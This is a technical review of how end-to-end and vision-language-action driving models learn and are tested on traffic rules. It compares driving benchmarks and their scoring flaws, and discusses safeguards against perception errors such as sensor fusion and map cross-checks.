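After learning to drive by imitation, vision-language-action models (VLAs) often go through reinforcement learning. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) used this second stage to teach a model parts of the UK Highway Code.

They started with a general network for images and text and about 20,000 images from CARLA. For each training image, the network had to reproduce an automated expert driver's throttle and steering, as well as a written explanation that software had composed from the car's data and a description of the scene.

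In the reinforcement stage, the model proposed four actions for each image. Software predicted where each action would take the car and checked the result against three rules, covering safe speed, following distance and giving way. The reward was

R = average rule score + 0.05 × share of rules satisfied − squared difference from the expert's action

An action scored 1 for each rule it satisfied and −1 for each it broke, counting only rules that applied to the scene. Suppose that only the giving-way rule applies, one of the four actions slows the car, and all four differ from the expert's action by a squared error of 0.1. The action that slows the car receives 0.95, and the others receive −1.1 each. The best-performing version of the method subtracts the group's average, −0.59, which leaves about 1.54 for slowing and −0.51 for each alternative, so training makes slowing more likely.

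After imitation alone, the model passed 92.9% of checks overall, but it never slowed in the test frames where it had to give way to pedestrians. After reinforcement learning, the best version slowed in all of those frames and passed 97.6% of checks overall. On icy roads, compliance with the safe-speed rule rose from 43.6% to 100%. Dagda and colleagues attribute the low starting figure to the expert's demonstrations, which didn't always follow the rules. Following distance improved only slightly.

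This is good evidence that explicit rules can teach a model behaviour that it doesn't learn by imitation. It is weaker evidence about driving, because the team tested the model on about 3,600 stored simulator images and never let its actions control a car. A separate vision-language model supplied facts such as "pedestrian waiting" for both training and testing. If that model missed a pedestrian, the giving-way rule did not apply and no violation was recorded. The reward also had no term for completing the trip, and the best version braked more and accelerated less than the others, so it may be too cautious in traffic. None of the three rules requires a stop at a stop sign.

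### Correct perception, wrong decision

Even a model that identifies a signal correctly may choose the wrong action. *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap between recognition and action with 6,650 questions about 1,295 still images from front cameras. The questions ask which object matters most, what state it is in, what the weather is, whether special conditions such as roadworks apply, what the car should do, and how risky a given action would be. For one image, the correct answers include "traffic light", "green" and "drive straight".

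GPT-4.1, which had the highest average, scored 73.7% on the state of the object but only 57.0% on the best action and 46.4% on special conditions. In two Qwen models that the team examined more closely, correlations between scores on different tasks were mostly weak, between −0.2 and 0.2. Identifying the right object was therefore a poor predictor of choosing the right action.

The team also used 60 pairs of nearly identical images that could call for different actions. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA chose the correct action for 44.6% of the individual images but never for both images in a pair. If its errors had been independent, it would have got both right in about 20% of pairs. It probably responded to what the two images had in common and missed the detail that should have decided the action.

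Tang and colleagues sort errors in the models' written reasoning into nine categories. The examples here are invented to show how each might appear on the road.

| Error category | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning error | The model reports a red light and concludes that the car may go |
| Semantic feature omission | It overlooks the flashing lights on a school bus |
| Hallucination | It reports a green arrow that does not exist |
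| Modality imbalance | It relies on the wording of the question and neglects the image |
| Spatial relation misjudgment | It places the stop line ten metres too far away |
| Limited logical inference | It goes on green without considering a pedestrian still crossing |
| Generalization deficit | It handles permanent signs but not a temporary one at roadworks |
| Decision boundary instability | A slight change in the image switches its choice from stop to go |
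| Target priority misjudgment | It puts keeping its speed above giving way |

Logical errors were the most common in both Qwen models, and omissions and hallucinations were the next most common. Some correct answers also came with faulty reasoning. The error categories overlap, however, and a model the team trained to assign them matched the human labels exactly in only 65% of cases. The team tested general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't represent the newest systems. A still image also can't show whether the car ahead is slowing.

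*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify which objects in recorded city scenes affect the car. For example, a green light may be the reason the car proceeds, a pedestrian at the kerb would matter only if they stepped out, and a parked car may not matter at all. The best of the 13 models tested, ten of which were built for driving, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly. Guessing would give about 46%, and four models did worse than that. Models that answered better did not predict better paths when the scene changed. Training for driving also seems to reduce accuracy on these questions, because the driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than the general models that shared their language networks.

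### Do the stated reasons cause the action?

A VLA may write "stop for the pedestrian" and then stop for some other reason. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested how much the text influences the path. They left the images unchanged and edited the model's text before it produced a path, for instance changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". They subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording and compared the remaining shift in the path with the shift caused by blanking the cameras.

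| Model | Shift when the text gives a different decision | Shift when the text is deleted | Path ends on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% of the camera effect | 26% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | About 0% | 7% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | Under 1% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path usually agreed with its text, but changing the decision in the text moved the path less than deleting the text did. Its stated reasons therefore describe the action fairly well but do little to cause it. The text had more influence on Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, but the path ended on the stated side less than half the time. That result may be partly an artefact of the test, which uses the side on which the path ends, so a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right would count as a contradiction.

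The team also edited the images to remove the object that a model had given as its reason. The model's new explanation no longer mentioned the object, which shows that the models' reasons respond to the images. But the new path did not always match the new explanation.

These tests used recorded scenes, so the predicted paths did not control a car. *VLADriveBench* (2026) ran three of the same models in closed-loop simulation. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports that the benchmark found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning affects its actions while ORION's does not, which is consistent with the table. Alpamayo's reasoning may affect its actions less on real roads, because the unfamiliar simulated images probably made the model rely more on its text.

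A model's design can explain some of the mismatch. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes models that produce text and a path from the same visual features, without requiring the path to follow the text. The model Dagda and colleagues trained also has separate outputs for actions and explanations. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) reports a training method that made actions and explanations agree more often but reduced path accuracy by about 5%.

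### Do instructions change the path?

Another way to test whether language controls a VLA is to give it conflicting instructions at the same place. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) did this in closed-loop CARLA simulation with 64 pairs of instructions, such as "turn left" and "continue straight". Each instruction had three wordings. A model that always turns left would succeed on half of the left-or-straight runs without completing any pair.

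The main result is that 93.2% of successful runs had no successful counterpart under the opposite instruction. This mainly reflects how seldom the models carried out the requests at all. The six main systems succeeded in only about 118 of 2,304 runs, or 5%. With success that rare, more than 90% of successes would lack a counterpart even if the two runs in each pair were independent. Some of the requests were demanding, such as parking in a numbered space or visiting two places in order.

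An open-loop test on recorded scenes gives better evidence that the models ignore instructions. The reference paths for the two instructions in a pair were on average 3.96 metres apart, but the two paths from each of four models differed by only 0.18 to 0.36 metres. A model can also drive well without following instructions. In 30 pairs of closed-loop tests in reconstructed real scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 never crashed or left the road and had a driving score of 97.17, but it did not complete any pair.

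Language2Drive tests whether models follow passengers' requests, not whether they obey road signs. Recorded driving contains far more signs than requests, so models trained on it may follow signs better. The same test design would work well for signs and signals, for example by running a model through the same junction twice and changing only the light from red to green.

### Poor images and misplaced confidence

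A model that can't read a sign should at least have low confidence in its answer. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do, by adding artificial glare, fog, motion blur and lens obstructions to images from four sets of driving questions. The five models, including Alpamayo 1.5, answered questions but did not drive.

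On questions about objects in city scenes, Qwen3.5-9B answered 42.1% correctly with clean images, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 49.5 percentage points. In glare, accuracy fell to 29.5% and the gap grew to 63.4 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was above 90% in both conditions, so a safeguard triggered by a drop in confidence would have been of little use.

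On questions from French driving-theory tests, the same model's accuracy stayed between 53.8% and 56.4% however the team altered the images. This may reflect robustness, but some of these multiple-choice questions may be answerable without much help from the picture. Reliability can also fall while accuracy holds steady. DriveFusionQA, a model trained on driving questions, did slightly better on the city scenes in glare than with clean images. Yet a measure of how well its uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones fell from 61.6% to 54.9%, where 50% is no better than chance.

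### What language adds and what it costs

The case for end-to-end models rests mainly on rare situations. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that models trained on millions of hours of driving respond appropriately to construction zones, emergency vehicles and unusual pedestrian behaviour without explicit programming. Adding language could let a model read worded signs. A detector with a fixed list of classes may have no class for "road closed except for residents", but a VLA could in principle read the sign and apply it. Hu and colleagues see clear benefits from language in closed-loop tests, citing the high Bench2Drive score of SimLingo, a VLA.

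In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested SimLingo more directly by running it repeatedly on Bench2Drive with and without its written reasoning. The reasoning improved driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. SimLingo's good score therefore doesn't show that writing out reasons helps it drive, although training on language may still have helped.

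Generating text also takes time. SimLingo needed about 1.4 seconds per step, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 19 metres. Ling and colleagues added a small network that determines at each step whether to generate text. This cut the average delay to 0.55 seconds and raised the success rate from 67.3% to 76.2%. A production system could be faster than this research code, but longer reasoning would still leave it less time to act.

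On the Bench2Drive routes that test traffic signs, SimLingo succeeded 77.2% of the time, rising to 84.7% with the added network. TF++, which uses lidar and no language, reached 82.1%. A model evidently does not need language to follow the signs in that simulator, but the routes do little to test unusual written signs, where language should help most.

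## What do driving benchmarks measure, and what do they miss?

SimLingo passed 77.2% of Bench2Drive's traffic-sign routes, which is different from obeying 77.2% of the signs. A car can obey every sign and signal on one of these routes and still fail it by hitting a cyclist who crosses its path. A benchmark reduces driving to a few numbers, and its formulas determine how much running a red light lowers them, if at all.

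### The CARLA driving score

Much closed-loop research on camera-based driving uses the CARLA simulator and a version of its scoring formula. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the score for each route is R × P, where R is the percentage of the route that the car completes and P is a penalty factor:

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j, and cⱼ is a coefficient for their severity. A car that completes its route but runs one red light has a penalty factor of 1/(1 + 0.40) = 0.714, so it scores 71.4 out of 100. If it runs two, it scores 100/1.8, or 55.6. The overall score is the mean of the scores for all routes.

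| Infraction | Coefficient | Score for a completed route with one such infraction |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.00 | 50.0 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.70 | 58.8 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.60 | 62.5 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 71.4 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.40 | 71.4 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 80.0 |

The formula can reward the wrong behaviour. A car that stops permanently at a red light 60% of the way along its route scores 60, but if it runs the light and finishes the route, it scores 71.4. A car that drives perfectly except for running one stop sign on every route averages 80.

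The previous formula in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplied the score by 0.70 for every red light a car ran. A car that ran one light in each tenth of its route would have 30 × 0.7³ = 10.3 points after 30% of the route, but only 100 × 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8 at the end. Entrants worked out that they could score higher by ending a run early, so CARLA changed the formula in March 2025. The same car would now have 13.6 points after 30% of the route and 20 at the end. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, and Bench2Drive, from 2024, adopted the older penalties.

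### Bench2Drive's 220 routes

CARLA's official routes are 7 to 10 kilometres long, and in 2024 they were so difficult that every entrant scored below 10. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) designed *Bench2Drive* to distinguish between weak models and show what each one was bad at. It covers 44 types of traffic situation, with five routes for each, about 150 metres long, in different towns and weather.

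Bench2Drive counts a route as a success if the car completes it with no infraction other than driving too slowly, as *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) explains. Its driving score also ignores slow driving because the benchmark reports efficiency separately, according to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). Hesitant driving therefore doesn't lower either of these two main results, as long as the car finishes in time.

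Jia and colleagues also grouped the situations into five skills: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and traffic signs. The traffic-sign group contains 18 of the 44 types, nearly all of them manoeuvres at junctions. In one, the car turns across a stream of cyclists, and in another it meets a vehicle that runs a red light. Only two types, covering ten of the 220 routes, are basic tests of stopping for a red light or a stop sign. A model that failed all ten and passed everything else would have a success rate of 95.5%, though a model that ignored lights would probably fail other junction routes too. No type is designed to test speed limits, no-entry signs or turn restrictions, and CARLA has no penalty for speeding.

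Models have improved quickly on the traffic-sign routes. The best model that Jia and colleagues tested in 2024 passed 57.2% of them, and the best in a June 2026 comparison by Ling and colleagues passed 85.5%.

### Why open-loop error cannot reveal a violation

Open-loop tests usually measure displacement error, the average distance between the positions a model plans and those of the recorded driver. This measure does not account for traffic rules. Suppose the recorded driver stops half a metre before a stop line. A plan to stop half a metre past the line is illegal, but it scores better than a plan to stop two metres earlier than the driver did, because its error is one metre instead of two.

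Averaging hides rare, large mistakes. If a model drives through a red light, which puts its path 10 metres off in one frame out of 1,000, its average error rises by only a centimetre.

The recording also corrects the model's mistakes, because each new frame puts the car back where the driver had it. If the driver is waiting at the line for a red light and the model plans to creep forward at 0.2 m/s, a two-second plan is never off by more than 0.4 metres. In closed-loop driving, the car would be two metres past the line after ten seconds.

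Jia and colleagues compared the two kinds of test by training several models on the same Bench2Drive data, measuring their open-loop error, and then letting them drive.

| Model | Average open-loop error | Driving score | Routes passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD-Base | 0.73 m | 37.7 | 9.5% |
| VAD | 0.91 m | 39.4 | 10.0% |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 m | 42.9 | 30.7% |
| TCP-traj | 1.70 m | 36.8 | 26.8% |
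| AD-MLP | 3.64 m | 9.1 | 0% |

UniAD had the smallest open-loop error, but TCP-traj, with more than twice the error, passed nearly three times as many routes. DriveAdapter and TCP-traj also learned from the internal features of an expert driving program, but this training advantage was not visible in their open-loop error. The failure of AD-MLP, which uses no cameras, was visible. Jia and colleagues conclude that open-loop error can show whether training has worked at all, but not which of two reasonably trained models drives better.

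Even that check is unreliable on the nuScenes recordings, because about three-quarters of the frames require only driving straight on, so a model can do well by continuing the car's current motion. In results compiled in *VLGA* (Yao, Kurra and colleagues, 2026), the average error of the driving model VAD falls from 0.72 to 0.37 metres when it receives the car's own speed and other motion data, which contain no information about signs.

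### How NAVSIM treats traffic lights

NAVSIM tests models on real camera images without measuring how closely they copy the driver. The model plans four seconds of driving from a recorded scene. A simple simulation then moves the car along that plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, and the score depends on what would have happened. *SimWAM* (2026) gives the formula for the first version:

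PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. Either failure reduces the score to zero. EP measures progress, TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time to collision, and C measures comfort. A plan that makes 80% of the possible progress and is otherwise perfect scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 91.7 on a scale of 100. It scores the same if it runs a red light without hitting anyone, because the formula has no term for traffic lights. *SafeDrive* (2026) lists this omission among the first version's faults.

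The second version, from 2025, adds traffic-light compliance (TLC) and driving direction (DDC) as multipliers, and replaces the comfort term with lane keeping (LK) and two measures of comfort (HC and EC):

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

A plan that runs a red light now scores zero, however good it is otherwise. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) describes an exception that waives a penalty if the recorded human driver broke the same rule. This avoids penalizing a model for map errors or reasonable departures from the rules, but it also lets a model run a red light without penalty wherever the human did.

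Neither formula has a term for stop signs or speed limits. The older benchmark nuPlan, which gives planners the positions of objects instead of images, does score speed limits. Obeying them counts for 4 of the 16 points in its weighted average, so a car that speeds throughout but is otherwise perfect can still score 75 out of 100.

NAVSIM is also only partly closed-loop. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comfortably Stuck* that the model makes one plan and cannot revise it. The simulation lasts four seconds, which is long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 56 metres and reach a nearby red light, but too short for the model's errors to build up.

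A harder set of scenes called navhard partly fixes this. Its second stage retests the model from shifted positions, according to *TerraTransfer++* (2026), using images made by Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a photographed scene from many small coloured blobs so that software can draw it from a new viewpoint. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) says that the score for each real scene is multiplied by a weighted average of the scores for its simulated follow-ups, in which those nearest the end of the model's plan count most. A model that scores 0.9 on the real scene and averages 0.5 on the follow-ups gets 0.45. Navhard is small, with 450 scenarios compared with 12,146 in the standard test, navtest (*SV-WAM*, 2026).

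### The best results in late 2026

On the first version of NAVSIM, models have almost caught up with the recorded drivers, who score 94.8. *EponaX* (2026), from November, reports 92.5. Wizwand's *Human Driver*, a web page that collects results, lists a method from May 2026 that matches the drivers' total but makes more progress and is less safe. It drives faster or farther than they do, scoring 91.9 for progress against their 87.5. It also crashes more often, scoring 99.2 for avoiding collisions against their 100, and scores 97.2 for time to collision, again against their 100.

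*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports the highest Bench2Drive results. The system adds hand-designed skills to an existing driving model, including one that keeps track of red lights and stop signs. Adding these skills to a model called AutoMoT raised its driving score from 89.68 to 97.71 and the share of routes it passed from 75.45% to 92.73%. PDM-Lite, an expert program that reads the true state of the simulated world instead of using cameras, passed 92.27%, which is one route fewer out of 220.

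The developers had refined these skills using records of the system's own runs, including runs on Bench2Drive, so part of the gain may be specific to that benchmark. They used Longest6, a set of 36 longer routes, only for testing. There the system raised AutoMoT's driving score from 25 to 52, still far below 97.71. Long routes are harder partly because they give a car more chances to fail. A car with a 92.73% chance of passing each of ten difficult situations will pass all ten only 47% of the time.

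### A simulated car that ignores its sensors

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues programmed a simulated car to drive at a constant 5 m/s (18 km/h) towards the next point on its route without using its sensors, so it never slowed for signs or lights. On a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, it scored 48.57, within five points of two of the most cited camera-based models, UniAD (53.42) and VAD (52.37).

The benchmark's standard software can also override a model's steering. Under certain conditions, it substitutes an angle towards the next route point, and in some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames. When the team switched this off, UniAD's score fell to 19.76 and it passed no routes, while VAD's score hardly changed. Two models' scores may therefore not be comparable unless both did their own steering. The team tested the correction on only ten routes and these two older models, so the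 finding does not show that recent high scores are inflated.

The benchmark's comfort score is also flawed, because it rises with the time the car spends standing still. The correlation between the two was 0.97 across eight models, so a car that gets stuck at a junction appears to drive smoothly.

### Changing one thing in a familiar scene

Models are usually tested on the same types of CARLA situation they trained on. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of routes with 17 new types of situation to find out how much of the models' success is memorisation. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains something the models have not encountered in training, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian.

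The success rates of seven learned models fell by an average of 22.8% on the changed routes. SimLingo's, for example, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. A rule-based program with access to the true state of the simulation still passed 95.3% of them, so the changes had not made the routes impossible.

In one new situation, snow, stickers or other textures cover part of a stop sign. Three of the four strongest models stopped as before, but SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of runs. SimLingo still saw the signs but stopped farther from the line than usual, which CARLA counted as failing to stop. From the infraction count alone, a researcher would have blamed perception. Each new situation has only about six pairs of routes, each run three times, so the increase may come from about five runs.

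On other routes the cars failed to act on what they had detected. When vehicles blocked the whole road, TransFuser++, a model that uses a camera and lidar, correctly detected a vehicle ahead but planned to drive on at full speed. When a wall stood across the road, in most cases with a picture of a road printed on it, the four strongest models all went from nearly perfect results to complete failure. TransFuser++ had the distance to the wall from its lidar, but it had never learned in training to stop for a wall in its lane.

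### Thirty-four signs in TrafficSignBench

None of these benchmarks tests more than a few traffic rules. *TrafficSignBench*, released in September 2026, covers 34 signs, each with a program that detects violations. The selection started from the Russian traffic code and the signs in use in Moscow, but between 84% and 100% of the 34 signs have an equivalent in each of the six other countries checked, including Germany, the United Kingdom and China.

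There are fewer types of test situation (29) than signs, because some signs only end a restriction or duplicate another rule. Six types concern priority, four speed, eight obstacles and reserved lanes, and eleven the choice of route. For each type, the team placed the sign on 100 sections of a real Moscow road map, kept 20 of them for testing, and made ten variations of each, which gives 29 × 20 × 10 = 5,800 test scenes. The team designed the scenes so that a car can't comply by accident. At a yield sign, a line of cars sets off along the main road just as the test car approaches. Where a sign closes a road, the closed road is the shorter route to the destination.

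A run succeeds only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Without the second condition, a car could score well by crashing or getting stuck before it could break the rule.

Eight of the 17 planners are standard ones, and another eight are the same planners with explicit rules added by the team, such as braking before a stop line. The last is PlanT-2, a learned planner, with further training on about 29,000 successful runs by the rule-following versions. The table shows some of the results.

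| Planner | Driving score | Reached destination | Collided | Obeyed the sign and reached destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent driver model | 35.7 | 66.4% | 21.0% | 7.2% |
| Its best random variant | 27.6 | 51.8% | 19.2% | 9.0% |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 39.6 | 73.7% | 21.0% | 2.9% |
| PlanT-2 (imitation learning) | 28.6 | 56.1% | 43.3% | 5.9% |
| PlanT-2 with further training | 74.2 | 74.8% | 12.0% | 72.3% |
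| CaRL with explicit rules | 80.9 | 81.3% | 13.0% | 80.0% |

The standard planners succeeded in 2.9% to 9.0% of cases, while further training raised PlanT-2's success rate from 5.9% to 72.3%. In most of its remaining failures, the trained planner obeyed the sign but then crashed, left the road or otherwise failed to arrive. This happened in 24.7% of the 5,800 runs, while the planner broke the sign's rule in only 3.4%. These violations were concentrated at crosswalks and roundabouts, where obeying the sign depends on other people's movements.

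Most of the improvement disappears without the signs' identities. As described earlier, removing them lowered the result from 72.8% to 15.4% in a subset of 580 scenes. That is still well above the original PlanT-2's result, so the training also taught the planner something about driving in these scenes that does not depend on signs.

### What the low scores show

The standard planners scored low partly because of the test's design, since none of them had explicit access to the rules. Five of the eight are versions of the intelligent driver model, which has no input for signs. When the shortest route uses a closed road, a planner without information about the closure has no basis for choosing another route. All of the standard planners scored 1.1% or less on route choice, as would be expected without that information.

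Part of PlanT-2's low score on TrafficSignBench may also come from the unfamiliar simulator. Gerstenecker and colleagues list its driving score as 92.4 on Bench2Drive, which runs in CARLA. TrafficSignBench runs in MetaDrive, where PlanT-2 collided in 43.3% of runs. A planner that crashes that often will miss many destinations whether or not it understands signs.

The team also argues that ordinary scores do not reflect rule compliance. It ranked nine planners (the eight standard ones and the retrained PlanT-2) by driving score and by sign success, and found a rank correlation of −0.20, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 opposite ones. With only nine planners, a correlation that small is indistinguishable from zero. The eight standard planners also all fall between 2.9% and 9.0%, so small differences decide their ranking. Correlating the scores themselves instead of the ranks gives about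 +0.92, almost entirely because the retrained planner is far ahead on both measures. When the team gave the standard planners explicit rules, both measures rose sharply for all eight.

The individual results support the argument better than the correlation does. Of the standard planners, CaRL had the best driving score and reached its destination most often, in 73.7% of runs, but it had the worst record on signs. It obeyed the sign and arrived in only 2.9% of runs.

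The planners that use signs receive them as perfect data, so the benchmark does not test perception. The subset results allow a rough estimate of how missed signs would affect the success rate. If a detector missed the sign for the whole approach in 10% of runs, and the planner behaved in those runs as it did when the signs had no identity, its success rate would be 0.9 × 72.8 + 0.1 × 15.4, or about 67%. Misread signs could lower it further.

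The task is also easier than real driving. Most scenes test one rule at a time, and the team left out restrictions that apply only at certain times or to certain vehicles, which are among the hardest for a car to interpret.

### Testing the camera and the rules together

A benchmark that connected camera errors to broken rules would have to combine features that existing ones have separately.

| Benchmark | Camera images | Car's actions change what follows | Signs and signals scored |
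|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | None | Yes | Speed limits |
| NAVSIM, first version | Real | No | None |
| NAVSIM, second version | Real, some redrawn | Only through prepared follow-up scenes | Traffic lights |
| Bench2Drive | Simulated | Yes | Traffic lights, stop signs |
| Fail2Drive | Simulated | Yes | Traffic lights, stop signs (some altered) |
| TrafficSignBench | None | Yes | 34 signs |

Fail2Drive comes closest, because it changes how a stop sign looks, keeps everything else the same and records whether the car stops. But it would need many more signs, and a rule checker that distinguishes stopping too early from not stopping. TrafficSignBench has the rules and the checkers but would need a simulator that produces camera images. Bench2Drive already has some of the necessary data. Zhang and colleagues note that it records the position and type of signs and lights, the state of each light,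 and the area where a light or stop sign applies to a car.

To separate failures to see from failures to decide, testers would have to run each approach to a sign twice, first giving the planner the sign as perfect data and then making it rely on the camera. If the car obeyed the sign in 97% of the first runs and 85% of the second, perception errors would account for the 12-point difference and the planner for the 3% of first runs that failed. An end-to-end model has no place to insert perfect data, so testers would have to change the image, for example by comparing a clean sign with a faded one and with no sign. Planner-based scores for detectors use a similar comparison, but they measure the change in the plan, not whether the car broke a rule.

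The remaining difficulty is the images. CARLA builds its scenes from a small stock of 3D models, so a network may see the same few stop signs thousands of times and learn their exact appearance, whereas real signs fade, bend and collect dirt in many different ways. Bench2Drive also compresses its images heavily in both training and testing, at JPEG quality 20 out of 100, which saves storage but blurs fine detail such as the digits on a distant sign. Jia and colleagues also found errors in CARLA, including some stop signs that exist only as markings on the ground, and they removed badly rendered clips by hand.

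Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is a necessary first step, but they do not claim that their results carry over to real roads. Their argument is reasonable for models trained in CARLA. A model trained on real images might fail there only because the simulated images differ from its training images, and still recognize real signs well.

Redrawing recorded scenes reduces this problem, because the signs, light and dirt come from real photographs. The images become less accurate as the simulated car moves away from the recorded camera positions, for example when it swerves or runs through a junction where the recorded driver stopped. They can still be useful for training. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained planners on a mixture of real and simulated scenes and raised their scores by up to 8.6 points on navhard and 2.9 on navtest. The navtest gain is better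 evidence about real driving, because navtest uses only real images, while some of the navhard gain may come from familiarity with simulated ones.

The most direct check would be to film a car approaching a real sign, recreate the approach in the simulator, and compare the distances at which the same model first responds to the sign. If the model responds at 40 metres on the road and 60 metres in simulation, the simulated car has an extra 20 metres to brake, so its record at stop signs will look better than the real car's.

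## Which safeguards catch a perception error before it causes a crash?

A car that recognises a stop sign 20 metres late may still stop in time if a safeguard makes up for the delay. The safeguard may be a second sensor, a map, a second network, a monitoring program or a person. It helps only if it works when the detector fails and acts while there is still room to brake. Safeguards also cause false alarms, which can make the car slow down or stop for no reason.

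### Combining sensors

Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of stopped vehicles, and each reports a vehicle on 1% of empty stretches of road. If their errors are independent and the car brakes when either sensor reports a vehicle, it misses 0.01% of vehicles but brakes needlessly on about 2% of empty stretches. If it brakes only when both report one, it misses about 2% of vehicles and brakes needlessly on 0.01% of empty stretches. Fusion software that weighs how strongly each sensor responds can do better than either rule, but engineers still have to decide how much needless braking to accept in order to miss fewer vehicles.

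All these figures assume that the sensors fail independently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this roughly holds even for cameras and lidar in bad weather, because the camera tends to miss real objects while the lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives a counterexample. Radar and lidar software both sometimes have trouble separating a stationary object from its background, so both may miss the same stopped car. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Using sensors that work on different principles makes such failures rarer but does not eliminate them.

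The way software combines sensor data matters too. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that when a car merges camera, radar and lidar data into one description of its surroundings, the sensors overlap but aren't independent. All three must work properly, so mud on the camera lens can spoil the whole description. The alternative is to build two separate channels, such as one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, each good enough for the car to drive on alone.

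Some faults are mismatches between sensors that each seem to work properly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes how vibration or heat can gradually shift a sensor's alignment while the car is driving. If a lidar turns by one degree, a pedestrian who is 60 metres away appears about a metre to one side of where the camera shows them. Timing faults also cause position errors, and if data arrive 0.2 seconds late, an oncoming car travelling at 50 km/h appears almost three metres from its true position.

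Sensor fusion can also hide a fault, because the software may compensate for a failing sensor without identifying it, so the car loses its backup unnoticed. Possenti and colleagues have released 94 software routines that add faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data so engineers can test whether their fault detectors respond.

### Checking signs against a map

A map can reveal a misread sign, and intelligent speed assistance in ordinary cars already combines map data with sign reading. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports road tests of three cars by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre. European approval tests measure the share of the distance over which a car shows the correct speed limit. Thatcham also measured how often the cars showed the correct limit when it changed.

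The worst car identified the speed limit correctly over 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the limit changes, while the best scored 98.39% and 90.3%. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* identifies the worst as the MG ZS. Scoring by distance makes these systems look better than they are, because long stretches with an unchanged limit outweigh brief errors where the limit drops. A car that sets its own speed most needs the correct limit at those drops.

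All three cars also displayed limits that do not exist in British law, such as 5 and 100 mph, although some of the low ones may have come from real signs on private land. Thatcham wants software to discard such values. That filter would cause few false alarms. It could not catch a 20 sign misread as a 70, because both are valid limits, but an up-to-date map could.

When the map and the camera disagree about the speed limit, the software must choose which limit to use. Suppose one limit in 200 has changed since the last map update, and the camera misreads one in 100 of the unchanged signs. The map is then wrong in only about a third of the disagreements. But a car that always used the map's limit would drive too fast wherever the limit had been lowered since the update. Choosing the lower limit protects pedestrians but may cause needless braking on a fast road. Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*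 notes that overestimated limits can be dangerous and underestimated ones frustrate drivers.

If a second car also reads the new limit, and its errors are independent of the first car's, the chance that the map is wrong rises to about 98%. But a sticker or branch that misleads one car will probably mislead the next. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) lists how best to combine sightings from several cars as an open question, and *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reliable detection of every local change as unsolved. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* warns drivers about navigation errors, new roads and roadworks.

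A network can also rely too heavily on its navigation map. *NavMapFusion* (2025) describes one that builds a detailed road map from sensor data and a basic navigation map. It sometimes left out parts of the road that the sensors could detect but the navigation map lacked. With more than 70% of the navigation map's lines removed, the network did worse than with no navigation map. Randomly removing 10% of the lines during training made the network more robust.

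### Three networks and a vote

N-version programming runs several different versions of a program and compares their answers. If three sign classifiers each misread 1% of images and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong on 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03% of images. If they fail on the same images, at least two are wrong on about 1%, so a majority vote is barely more accurate than a single classifier.

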